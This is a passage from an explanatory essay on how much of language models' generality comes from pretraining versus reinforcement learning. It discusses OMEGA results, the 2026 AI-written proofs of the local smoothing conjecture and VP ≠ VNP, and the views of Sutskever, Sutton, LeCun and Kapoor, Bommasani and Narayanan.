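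The evidence of a limit is stronger when a problem calls for an entirely different approach. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 points, from a starting score of 13%, but scores mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a strategy unlike those in training.

Reinforcement learning makes models more reliable and produces some new combinations of skills, but most of the skills it combines come from pretraining. The evidence for this comes mainly from small open models with short training runs. Nobody outside the leading companies has been able to repeat the experiments on those companies' largest systems.

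### The proofs of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 go far beyond anything in those experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions. That question, about the limits of efficient calculation, had been open since the late 1970s.

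The models can't have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had written them. The results also make it hard to argue that training a language model on checkable answers only refines abilities it already had. Even if a base model could sometimes get each individual step right, its chance of getting every step right in such a long proof would be far too small to measure.

The proofs are much less useful for working out how much of the generality came from predicting text. They came from systems that combined pretraining, reinforcement learning and long periods of reasoning, and a proof looks the same whichever part contributed most. No one has tested whether next-token prediction alone could have produced the proofs, and companies have little reason to find out because the combined methods work.

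### Where researchers put the credit

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end. He said that computers keep improving but there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research. He thought models still generalized much worse than people, and compared them to a student who has spent 10,000 hours practicing for programming contests and is not much good at anything else.

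Richard Sutton became more critical of language models after writing *The Bitter Lesson*. In a September 2025 interview, he said that they learn to imitate people and have no goals of their own in the world, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Earlier that year, he and David Silver had argued that human data was running out as a source of progress. They cited AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, which started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by practicing with a proof checker.

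The results from reinforcement learning partly support Sutton, since practice with feedback brought large gains that imitation had not. But the practice worked because the models had already been trained on a broad range of human text, and in the experiments with artificial tasks, practice achieved little without that training. Sutton forecast that learning from experience will replace training on human text, but so far it has only added to that training.

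Yann LeCun still held that language models could not lead to human-level intelligence, and left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world from video and other sensory data. Writing proofs and programs is a poor test of his view, because both consist entirely of symbols. If a robot whose model had learned mainly from text succeeded at unfamiliar physical tasks, that would be evidence against it.

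In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a different distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, between tasks with checkable results and open-ended ones. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. One would expect this gap if reinforcement learning drives recent progress, because the method needs results it can check. *SARL* (2026) calls this dependence a "bottleneck of verifiability".

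Skills learned from checkable problems may carry over to work that a person has to judge. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), people marked written proofs without knowing who had produced them. An early version of o1 did much better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, and beat the median student on one of the two exams, though the two models probably differed in more than their training on checkable problems. Where such skills don't carry over, a model's performance still depends mostly on pretraining and human feedback, the same two kinds of training that ChatGPT had in 2022.
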